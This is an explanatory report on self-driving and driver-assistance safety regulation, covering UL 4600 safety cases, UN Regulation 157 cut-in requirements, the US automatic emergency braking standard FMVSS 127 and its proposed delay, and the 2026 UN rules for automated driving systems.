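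The crash caused the halt in testing and Arizona's suspension of Uber's tests. It also prompted the reviews that led to most of the organisational changes, although the NTSB attributes the technical changes partly to continuing development. Pennsylvania had set up a task force on automated vehicles in 2016, but its members told investigators that the crash significantly influenced the testing guidance they issued in July 2018. California extended its rules to cover driverless operation in April 2018, too soon after the crash for this to be a response. NHTSA's self-assessments were still voluntary in April 2025, according to Axios.

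UL 4600, the standard for evaluating autonomous products, was going through approval when the NTSB reported on the crash in November 2019. The NTSB describes it as part of an industry effort to fill the gap left by missing federal and state rules, and doesn't attribute it to the crash.

### How UL 4600 works

UL 4600, a standard from the safety organisation UL, specifies what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must address. UL's *Intent and key principles* lists topics including risk analysis, the design process, testing, the validation of machine learning, data integrity, software tools and the vehicle's life cycle. The standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, and it doesn't prescribe any technology. "We're not standardizing the product," Phil Koopman of Edge Case Research, which developed the standard with UL, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs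 Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

Much of the detail in UL 4600 is in lists of prompts, which are topics the developer has to consider. Suppose one prompt is how the vehicle handles people who cross where they shouldn't. A developer in Uber's position in early 2018 would have had to write down that its software had no crossing goal for them, and then argue that something else kept them safe. Developers can leave out topics that don't apply to their vehicle, but they are also expected to add hazards that aren't listed, since UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the lists as non-exhaustive and the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

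The standard requires an independent assessor, but this person can work for the developer. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor, the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team judge its technical substance. The assessment report states how far the developer has met the standard's requirements but doesn't have to reveal the safety case's argument, so an outsider who reads the report can't check whether the reasoning is sound.

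The first edition of UL 4600 appeared on 1 April 2020. The second, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for safety cases, hazards, assessment, sensors and object tracking. The third extended the standard to driverless trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). It was still current in June 2026.

None of these editions would have covered Uber's tests in Tempe. UL 4600 is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, and it excludes the vigilance of human drivers and the road testing of prototypes. SAE International had already published guidelines on training and overseeing test operators in March 2015, but no federal or Arizona rule required Uber to follow them.

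### Working through a safety performance indicator

A safety case can become false after release if the software, the traffic or the weather changes. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to detect this. Each indicator sets a threshold for a measurement tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the evidence no longer supports the claim, and the developer has to correct the vehicle or the argument even if nobody has been hurt.

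Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars predict the paths of people crossing outside crosswalks early enough to brake gently. This claim depends on the software losing track of such a person at most once in 1,000 crossings. If the fleet encounters 20,000 such crossings in a month, the company should expect at most 20 losses. At that rate, chance alone would produce 30 or more losses in only about 2% of months, so the company sets its threshold at 30.

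One month the count is 46, or 2.3 per 1,000 crossings. The cars haven't hit anyone, but the assumption behind the claim is almost certainly wrong. Deaths are too rare to give such an early warning. Engineers find that the latest update makes the classification of people pushing bicycles at night unstable. The company returns to the previous version, or stops driving at night, until it has fixed the fault and collected new evidence. It also has to re-examine every broader claim that relied on this one.

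The indicator works only if the company counts the losses correctly. Uber's software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so a counter that relied on its labels would have recorded no lost pedestrian. The company therefore needs a separate check, such as people reviewing a sample of recordings or a slower model that also uses frames from after the event. The threshold must be high enough that false alarms don't lead engineers to ignore the indicator, but low enough that real faults are caught early.

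Uber could have applied the same method to its Tempe operators, although UL 4600 doesn't cover them. Uber's cameras already recorded where the operators were looking. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the operator looked towards the bottom of the console 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. If someone had been measuring long glances against a limit, they would have seen that the claim of constant supervision was false.

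### Paperwork and confirmation bias

Safety cases were in use long before self-driving cars. The Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, had one when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as a paperwork exercise and missed serious design flaws that had placed fuel near hot pipes. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having the people who operated the aircraft write them, and renaming them "risk cases".

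In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued more broadly that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She thought they should look for ways the system could cause harm. She also pointed out that there was little research on whether safety cases work better than other methods.

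Uber's test programme shows how a safety case could seem complete while leaving out evidence against it. In early 2018 the company could have claimed that a trained operator supervised every car, and cited its training course, phone ban and in-car cameras, all of which existed. An assessor who checked only for completeness might well have accepted the claim. The 18 operators caught using phones would have come up only if someone had looked for evidence against it.

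Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, tries to make that search part of writing the safety case. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that users of the method write defeaters into the case alongside the claims, and must either refute each one or openly accept it as a residual risk. They aim for a judgement that no credible new information would overturn. For the claim about supervision, an obvious defeater is that operators stop watching after many uneventful trips. Uber could have answered it with the attention monitoring and second crew member that it introduced after the crash. If Uber had accepted the risk instead, a manager would have had to put that decision in writing.

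Chen and colleagues, who work at the University of Warwick and the driving-software company Wayve, also report that teams sometimes write the safety argument to document decisions they have already made. They add that writing and updating a safety case by hand is slow and expensive when the software changes quickly. They propose standard templates and automation, which would reduce the cost of keeping a safety case current but could also make it easier to produce one that nobody has thought about.

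They also concede that Assurance 2.0 has not solved confirmation bias or the practical handling of defeaters. A developer who writes its own defeaters can choose ones that are easy to refute. An outside assessor with access to the operators' videos would have less reason to do so, but UL 4600 lets the developer decide whether to use one.

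## Numerical pass marks for lane keeping and emergency braking

A rule that sets numerical performance requirements leaves the developer less to decide than a safety case does. Two such rules specify situations in which a car must avoid a collision. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, applies to level 3 systems on motorways. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), the American standard on automatic emergency braking, applies to ordinary cars and requires them to brake when the driver brakes too weakly or not at all.

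### The cut-in condition

Regulation 157 came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* notes that the original version covered speeds only up to 60 km/h, which on a motorway mostly means traffic jams. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

One clause deals with cut-ins, in which a slower vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. The text published by Lexploria, a legal database, sets two preconditions: the other vehicle keeps a steady speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before a reference point. That point comes when its front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The automated car must then avoid a collision if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is greater than

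v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term covers the braking. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² closes the gap by v_rel²/(2 × 6) metres before it matches the other vehicle's speed, and dividing this distance by v_rel gives a time. The second term allows 0.35 seconds before the brakes take effect.

Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other vehicle cuts in at 40 km/h. The closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s, so the threshold is 5.56/12 + 0.35 = 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. If the other vehicle cuts in 5 metres ahead, the automated car must not hit it. For a car at 130 km/h and a lorry that pulls out at 80 km/h, the threshold is 1.51 seconds, or 21 metres.

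The automated car will have watched the other vehicle drift sideways for 0.72 seconds before the 0.35-second delay begins, a delay that looks too short for a human. This gives the car about 1.07 seconds to detect the movement, decide that it is a cut-in and apply the brakes. A sensor that takes ten readings a second would provide about ten in that time. Engineers can divide the time between perception, prediction and braking, and test each part against its share. The regulation doesn't specify whether to use a neural network or hand-written code. Developers can also program a condition this simple into a runtime monitor, as some do with formal driving rules.

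### A model of the careful driver

When the specific clauses don't cover a situation, Regulation 157 requires the car to minimise risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. To make this testable, the regulation defines that driver as a computer model. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that a vehicle leaving its usual position in the lane is a risk, and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Deceleration then rises to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) over 0.6 seconds.

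In the example with a 20 km/h speed difference, this driver would need about 1.8 seconds from first noticing the movement to avoid a collision, or an initial gap of 10 metres. The cut-in condition gives the automated car about 1.5 seconds, or 8.5 metres, if its 0.72 seconds start at the same moment. The cut-in condition is therefore somewhat stricter than the model driver's standard, although the car brakes less hard than the driver.

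Assessors use the model mainly to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. They simulate a scenario with the model driver in place of the automated system. If the model driver avoids the crash, the automated system has to avoid it too; otherwise the system only has to reduce the severity. Nolte and colleagues point out that the regulation expects automated systems to prevent only some of the crashes that a competent human could not, and so accepts a residual risk. A model driver that reacts slowly makes approval easier, because more crashes count as unpreventable.

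*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the amended regulation offers two models for this purpose. Both cover three types of motorway event: a vehicle cutting in, a vehicle ahead leaving the lane and exposing a slower one, and a vehicle ahead braking. The first model brakes hard once a measurement such as time to collision crosses a threshold. The second, the Joint Research Centre's fuzzy safety model, grades the danger on a continuous scale and brakes in proportion, so it can begin braking gently before the situation is critical.

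The regulation adopted both models before anyone had validated them against human behaviour in real emergencies. Researchers later simulated them in 38 cut-in near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving. The first model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it collided in three cases where they had avoided a crash. The fuzzy model generally braked much earlier than the humans, possibly because it overreacted to small sideways movements. The choice of model could therefore decide whether a crash counts against a manufacturer.

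The sample put the models at a disadvantage because it contained only events in which a human had avoided a crash, sometimes perhaps by luck. The models also only brake, whereas a human might steer into an empty lane. But the three collisions are still a problem for the regulation, because a manufacturer could show that a crash was unpreventable according to the first model even though an ordinary driver had prevented it.

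### What makers built for Regulation 157

In December 2021 the German authorities approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under Regulation 157. Drive Pilot was a level 3 system for the S-Class that drove at up to 60 km/h on motorways. Because the driver may be reading when a component fails, the regulation gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins to stop by itself. The car needs working brakes and steering throughout, so Mercedes fitted a second set of actuators for both and a backup power supply. It also added lidar, a moisture sensor in the wheel arch to detect wet roads, and a rear camera and microphones to detect approaching emergency vehicles. The regulation also requires a data recorder that logs when the system is on, when it issues a takeover request and when it makes an emergency manoeuvre.

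BMW followed in 2024 with a level 3 system for the 7 Series, also limited to 60 km/h. By then the regulation had allowed 130 km/h for more than a year. Mercedes raised its limit to 95 km/h in 2025 and left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class it introduced in January 2026.

The legal speed limit held level 3 cars back at first, but not after 2023. At higher speeds a car needs to see further and stay safe over a longer distance while the driver takes back control. It covers 361 metres during the 10-second takeover period at 130 km/h, compared with 167 metres at 60 km/h. The regulation's demands made the cars expensive to equip, but any system that lets the driver look away would need much of the extra hardware, so it is hard to blame the numerical limits for the slow spread of level 3 cars.

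### The American braking standard

American regulators first tried a voluntary approach, under which 20 manufacturers promised in 2016 to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all new cars and light trucks. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system could qualify by slowing the car by at least 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both tests. A car that approached an obstacle at 25 mph and hit it at 15 mph could therefore pass.

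About 90% of new light vehicles had some form of automatic braking by the 2022 model year. But NHTSA noted in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occurred in crashes above 25 mph, where the automakers' voluntary pledge set no performance requirement. Congress had ordered a binding standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued it as FMVSS 127 in May 2024.

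Under the standard, a new car must avoid contact with a vehicle ahead of it at speeds up to 62 mph, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA's proposal, most of which the final rule kept, included tests at up to 50 mph in which the driver does not brake and tests at up to 62 mph in which the driver also brakes.

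The pedestrian tests use a mannequin, in daylight and in darkness. The dark tests matter most because 77% of pedestrian deaths in the United States occur in the dark. Engineers can improve a car's results with stronger headlights, more sensitive cameras, radar, or more night-time images in the training data. The mannequin may influence which sensors they choose. A thermal camera can detect a warm person on an unlit road but would have trouble with a mannequin at air temperature, so adding a thermal camera would do little to improve the car's results. Commenters raised the mannequin's thermal characteristics with NHTSA during the rulemaking.

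NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. It set a deadline of 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers and gave small ones another year.

### The dispute over feasibility

Manufacturers objected mainly to the no-contact requirement at high speed. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that they considered stopping for a vehicle ahead from 62 mph unrealistic. John Bozzella, president of their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, said the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety.

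Physics partly supports this objection. By the same reasoning as in the UN formula, a car that can brake at 7 m/s² must start braking v/(2 × 7) seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle. At 25 mph that is 0.8 seconds, when the driver has little time left to steer away. At 50 mph it is 1.6 seconds, when an attentive driver may still be planning to change lanes. At the higher speed, the software must therefore start braking earlier, with weaker evidence that a crash is coming. If the car brakes unnecessarily, a car behind may hit it. Uber had tried to reduce such false alarms by suppressing braking for one second.

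NHTSA replied in 2024 that the requirements were achievable. In its tests, many cars from the 2019 and 2020 model years had repeatedly avoided the vehicle or mannequin, even at speeds above those in its existing procedures. The proposal also included two tests for false alarms. The final rule gave manufacturers more than five years to comply fully, up from four in the proposal. In November 2024 the agency responded to industry petitions with an amendment, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The amendment clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian. The agency denied the other requests.

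The Alliance challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025, when the new administration asked for time to review the rule. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031 and the deadline for small manufacturers to September 2032. The proposal has a 60-day comment period, and the 2029 deadline remains the law until the agency issues a final rule, although NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes the change as an extension.

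NHTSA now says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Its preliminary tests of 2025 models found the cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. This doesn't quite contradict the 2024 finding, since a car can pass a test repeatedly without passing it every time. BodyShop Business' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking* notes that the standard allows no contact in any test involving a vehicle ahead. If a car succeeds in 95% of attempts, its chance of completing 20 runs without contact is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To have a 95% chance of completing all 20, it could fail at most about once in 390 attempts.

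Manufacturers certify their own cars. According to the agency's notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the current deadline might leave them unable to certify some cars, which they would then be prohibited from selling. They also make many design decisions years before a car goes on sale, so they need to know the deadline well in advance.

Safety groups reject the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls it unnecessary because the original deadline was still almost three years away. The group also finds it odd that the government is speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which depend on automatic braking, while giving manufacturers more time to meet the braking rule in ordinary cars.

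If the benefits arrive two years later, NHTSA's own estimate implies a total loss of roughly 724 lives, or two years of the full annual benefit, however long new cars take to replace old ones. This figure assumes that no manufacturer complies early and that the original deadline was achievable. It leaves out any deaths that unreliable systems might cause by braking without reason, a risk on which NHTSA is now asking for data.

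### Night-time ratings

A published test can also influence design even if it has no legal force, because manufacturers want good ratings. IIHS began to rate pedestrian braking in 2019, at first only in daylight. In 2022, its research found that the technology reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter overall but found no benefit on unlit roads at night. A manufacturer could therefore earn a top rating with a system that didn't help on those roads, where many pedestrians die.

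IIHS then added a night-time test. In the first results, in August 2022, only four of 23 models earned the highest rating. These results are a useful baseline because engineers had designed the cars before IIHS published any night-time ratings. IIHS says current systems can typically detect pedestrians, and it partly credits its own test. It also says manufacturers have responded to a tougher test for collisions with other vehicles, introduced in 2024, which uses higher speeds and adds a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets.

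The ratings plausibly improved perception at night, but cameras and neural networks were also improving over the same period. A stronger test would compare night-time scores with performance in dark conditions that the institute doesn't test, or with manufacturers' progress in countries without such ratings. NHTSA's difficulties with 2025 models in low light show that any improvement was incomplete three years after the first night-time results. However, the two programmes use different tests, so a car could do well in one and badly in the other.

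Ratings also tend not to get a safety feature into every car. In the federal rating programme, about 65% of new vehicles met the tests for braking behind another vehicle. NHTSA observed earlier that only about 70% of vehicles had electronic stability control or rear-view technology while those features were rated but not mandatory. It doubted that ratings would work even that well for pedestrian braking, because that feature protects people other than the car's buyer.

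NHTSA planned to add pedestrian braking to the federal ratings from the 2026 model year, but postponed this by a year (NHTSA, 2025). Manufacturers had complained that the agency hadn't published the procedures for its pedestrian crash tests, a different part of the same update. Their complaint applies to any numerical target, because a test speed is of little use to an engineer without the lighting, the dummy and the permitted error. The 2026 proposal for FMVSS 127 still has to clarify how far the actual test speed may differ from the nominal speed.

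### Clear numbers and narrow tests

Nolte and colleagues describe two ways to make a safety regulation more concrete: specific measurements and checklists, or precise definitions of terms such as safety and risk. With measurements, a small company can calculate whether its car meets the cut-in condition without guessing what an assessor will think, and an outside laboratory can repeat the test. If the car fails, the company can't argue for a pass, as it might with a safety case.

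Manufacturers met the voluntary braking pledge, and some systems became much better than it required, but the pledge itself gave nobody a reason to improve braking above 25 mph. Regulators can reduce this problem by testing a wider range of conditions. FMVSS 127 also requires automatic braking at speeds above those that NHTSA tests, which discourages manufacturers from switching the system off just beyond the test range. But above 62 mph the standard doesn't require the car to avoid contact, so a weak response might be enough to comply.

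Narrow tests are riskier when perception is learned. If a team trains its network heavily on recordings of the official mannequin, the network may learn the mannequin's shape and gait better than those of people in wheelchairs or on crutches. The score would then improve without making those pedestrians any safer. The random scenarios that the International Transport Forum recommends would make it harder to train for the test, but they would also make it harder for laboratories to reproduce each other's results.

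Regulation 157 sets fixed numerical limits, but it also has a broader requirement that the system match a careful driver, and it requires an assessment of the manufacturer's safety documentation. This combination suits motorways, where a few manoeuvres account for much of the conflict between vehicles. City junctions involve far more combinations of people, vehicles and right of way, and the UN's later rules for driverless vehicles rely on a safety case to cover them.

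## The United Nations rules of 2026 for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation No. 185. Both cover automated driving systems from level 3 upwards, including vehicles with nobody on board who could take over, and both centre on a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, says the draft GTR took roughly ten years to finalise. According to session reports collected in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the Forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied less on strict pass/fail tests than on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service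 monitoring.

### Two instruments for two treaties

The Forum wrote two texts because its members belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, explains the difference. Under the 1958 Agreement, an authority approves a vehicle type and the other countries that apply the regulation recognise that approval. Under the 1998 Agreement, the Forum produces templates, and each country decides whether and how to write them into its own law. The 1998 arrangement suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and there is no approval authority. The drafters kept the technical requirements common to both texts and varied the administrative parts. One late amendment to the GTR, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, replaced "approval authority" with "assessment".

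| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Used by | EU, Japan, South Korea and others | United States, China, Canada and others |
| Legal effect | Binds the countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals | None until a country adopts it in national law |
| Start | 30 January 2027 at the earliest | Established by the vote of 24 June 2026 |

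The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on 30 July that Regulation 185 will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It will enter into force the day it is adopted. It will not bind a country that objects, and a country that agrees to it can still give notice that it won't start applying it on that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected date for the framework's entry into force of about a month after the vote, which fits neither instrument.

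GTR 26 had no such waiting period. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the Forum's vote establishes a global technical regulation, and each country should then begin to incorporate all or part of it. A country that finds it can't must explain why in writing. GTR 26 has therefore existed since June, but manufacturers have no duties under it until a country adopts it.

The Forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they make sense for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. Otherwise, a driverless vehicle could have met the new rules but failed an old one written for vehicles with a driver's seat.

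### What a manufacturer must supply

An automated driving system has to avoid collisions, obey traffic law and handle the change between automated and manual driving, and the manufacturer has to show that it does. For example, suppose a company wants approval for a robotaxi, and one hazard is a pedestrian who steps out from behind a stopped bus.

The company needs a safety management system that covers the whole life of the vehicle, and someone has to audit it. The auditor might ask who identified the bus hazard, who decided how fast the robotaxi may pass a bus, and how a report of a near miss would reach that person. Uber had no such system when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. A good audit result shows that the company is organised to find hazards, but not that the robotaxi stops in time.

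If a robotaxi takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 16 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 10 metres from 30 km/h. Its engineers therefore make it slow to 30 km/h beside stopped buses, and they claim that it will avoid anyone who steps out at least 12 metres ahead. To test this claim, they vary the pedestrian's speed, the light and the view in simulation, repeat some of the cases on a track with a dummy, and check on public roads that the robotaxi slows down for buses.

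The rules require the company to prove that its simulator is credible. Suppose the simulated robotaxi stops 2 metres short of the dummy, but the real one stops only 1.2 metres short on the track. The simulator overstates the gap by 0.8 metres, so a simulated run that ends with half a metre to spare is no evidence of safety. The company also has to repeat the comparison on wet roads and at other speeds, because the error may be larger there. This requirement gives developers a reason to invest in realistic simulators and to keep collecting track data when they might otherwise have stopped.

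The safety case organizes the results into claims, arguments and evidence. A type-approval authority reviews it under Regulation 185, while a country may designate another assessor under GTR 26. The authority may also want to test the vehicle. China, Britain and SAE International all proposed wording on such confirmatory tests in late 2025, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*.

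The vehicle must also carry a data recorder so that investigators can find out what the system was doing after a crash. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor their performance and report significant safety events to the authorities. In the example, the company could count how often its robotaxis pass a stopped bus at more than 30 km/h, which would warn it of a fault before anyone was hurt. Industry groups asked in December 2025 for clearer provisions on the confidentiality of in-service reports. How authorities apply those provisions will determine what the public learns from the reports.

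Useful warning signs are hard to choose. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented a test of possible signs in October 2026, using recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

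That is still compatible with a threshold that flags 80% of crashes but also 20% of normal driving. If one stretch in 10,000 ends in a crash, only about one in 2,500 flagged stretches would, so a manufacturer couldn't treat each flag as a failure. It could watch whether flags became more common after a software update, although an indicator that works for human drivers may not work as well for a system with faster reactions.

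### Handing over and stopping

The rules distinguish features that need a fallback user, a person who takes over on request, from features that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, explains that the system must check that the fallback user is ready before transferring control. If nobody takes over, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state.

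Within months of the vote, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council warned that readers could take this part of the text to mean that a vehicle must start handing over whenever the user asks. They proposed that even a vehicle that needs no fallback user should first check that the person is available to drive. The vehicle would then reduce its control gradually, and could increase it again if the driving became unsafe. Under this proposal, a developer would need cameras or other sensors to watch the occupant, even in a vehicle that can finish every trip alone. Britain also listed open questions about the mitigated risk condition, including what the manufacturer must record and report after a vehicle has stopped in this way.

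### Who is the competent and careful driver?

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, a central principle of the new rules is that a system must be free of unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. UN Regulation No. 157, the older rule for lane keeping on motorways, defines that driver as a computer model with fixed reaction times. The new rules leave it to the manufacturer to explain how it determined and applied the standard.

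Britain proposed this approach for the accompanying guidance on 31 May 2026, in a paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). The same source summarises a later version, which adds that manufacturers may combine several methods and that no single method is presumed better. Manufacturers have to allow for national differences and take care in selecting any data on human drivers. The example methods either compare the system with a reference driver or look at behaviour.

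The choice can decide whether a crash counts against the manufacturer. Suppose a person steps out from behind the bus, 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. A reference driver with Regulation 157's reaction time of 1.15 seconds would cover 12.8 metres before the brakes began to act, and would hit the person at full speed. By this standard, nobody could have prevented the crash. But a careful driver might have expected someone to appear and slowed to 20 km/h, and with the same reactions would then have stopped in 10 metres. A manufacturer that starts from careful behaviour would therefore have to count the crash as preventable.

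The best argument for leaving the standard open is that much of careful city driving is anticipating trouble, which a model that only measures how fast a driver brakes does not capture. The models in Regulation 157 cover only three kinds of motorway event. Writing fixed models for every junction, cyclist and delivery van would take years, and manufacturers would tune their systems to match the models. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members run licensing and registration, supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones (AAMVA (2026)). Siddartha Khastgir, who heads Safe Autonomy at the University of Warwick's manufacturing group, expects the technology-neutral approach to prevent the fragmented national rules that have made extra work for developers (University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026)).

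However, a manufacturer can choose a driver who is easy to match. In the earlier example of a cut-in with a speed difference of 20 km/h, Regulation 157's driver needs a gap of 10 metres to avoid a collision. A driver who reacts 0.35 seconds faster needs 8 metres, and one who reacts 0.35 seconds more slowly needs 12. If another car cuts in 11 metres ahead, a manufacturer that has chosen the slow driver can call the crash unpreventable, while a competitor that has chosen either of the others can't. Both could hold valid approvals, and a buyer couldn't tell that they had met different standards. A small developer also can't calculate in advance whether it will pass. Holzer, in *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, calls the driving skills that the rules demand "manageable", which suggests that not everyone considers the standard high.

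An authority could limit this problem without a complete model of city driving. For the few motorway events that Regulation 157 already covers, it could ask manufacturers to justify any reference driver slower than the regulation's. The guidance wouldn't require the authority to do this, because the draft described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) explains the requirements without adding new ones.

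### Artificial intelligence and software updates

The rules don't specify what kind of driving software developers must build, but the draft GTR of November 2025 included a statement on the use of artificial intelligence. CLEPA, which represents parts suppliers, and OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers, wanted the statement clarified and submitted the latest version of their proposal on 19 December 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists the proposal among the papers related to the draft. A month later GRVA, the Forum's working party on automated vehicles, approved the draft with amendments.

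The debate has since moved on to end-to-end models. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the drafting group identify the issues these models raise, discuss whether they need separate requirements, and amend the rules if necessary. In Japan's view, the models respond flexibly to traffic and are cheaper to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. But it is hard to see how such a model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of a crash.

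The crash in Tempe illustrates the last of these concerns. Investigators could explain it because Uber's software had recorded each classification of Elaine Herzberg and each path it predicted for her. An end-to-end model may not produce these intermediate results. A recorder would then store only the camera footage and the car's actions, and investigators would have to infer why the car acted as it did. The European Commission had already made a proposal on data storage for end-to-end systems in March 2025. If regulators eventually require records that a person can interpret, developers will have a reason to train their models to output detected objects and predicted paths as well as steering and braking. They would also have to show that these outputs reflect what the model used to decide.

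In September 2025 the University of Warwick's manufacturing group submitted a proposal for guidance on assessing the datasets used to train automated driving systems. In October 2026 the Netherlands went further and suggested an audited management system for AI, covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring in operation. Under this system, authorities would regulate how a company develops its models, and wouldn't need AI tests for each product or a new approval for each updated model.

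This proposal could speed up development, because a company with an approved process could release each retrained version after its own checks, without waiting for a fresh approval. However, if retraining invalidates earlier proof of safety, as Ullrich and colleagues argue, a company can follow its process correctly and still release a model that has become worse at recognising cyclists. The Dutch approach would be easier to defend if the audited process included a fixed set of tests that every new version had to pass, and the authority could inspect the results.

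The adopted rules don't yet specify how much a system may change before the authority must review it again. They draw on the UN's existing regulations on software updates and cybersecurity, but a May 2026 list of future work, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, includes "system updates and thresholds". In November 2025, Britain proposed deleting a paragraph on validating software updates. About a week later, SAE International asked for clarity on what happens to the safety case when a company moves into a new area, which may change the risk even if the software stays the same.

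### European, British and Chinese rules

The EU already has its own law for driverless vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), most recently consolidated in March 2026. It covers only fully automated vehicles, whereas Regulation 185 also covers level 3 cars. European authorities can use the EU regulation now, but they cannot yet use Regulation 185. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its type-approval framework, after which manufacturers would need approval under it to sell vehicles at level 3 and above. Regulation 185 also has a wider reach, because countries outside the EU will recognise approvals under it.

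Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets almost the same human standard as the UN rules, that of "careful and competent" drivers, and requires the government to put it into effect through a statement of safety principles. The principles must also aim for automated vehicles to make British roads safer overall. A robotaxi fleet could drive as well as careful people do and still miss that aim, for example if it drew passengers away from trains and added traffic. The UN standard covers the system's performance but not the fleet's effect on road safety in general.

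China's representative told GRVA in January 2026 that the country's national regulation follows the draft GTR but has "additional and more detailed provisions" (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). China also submitted at least a dozen papers to the drafting group in 2025, on subjects from confirmatory tests to the definition of an ordinary traffic scenario. Detailed provisions make it clearer to developers what they have to achieve. But a company that sells in both China and Europe will have to meet China's detailed provisions and also persuade a European authority with a safety case, so the common framework will save it less work than a uniform global rule would.

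### Approvals and the people who judge them

No manufacturer has an approval under Regulation 185, because the regulation can't enter into force before 30 January 2027. GTR 26 doesn't provide for approvals itself, though a country might create them when it adopts the text. So there is no evidence yet on whether the rules make vehicles safer or how long approval takes. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

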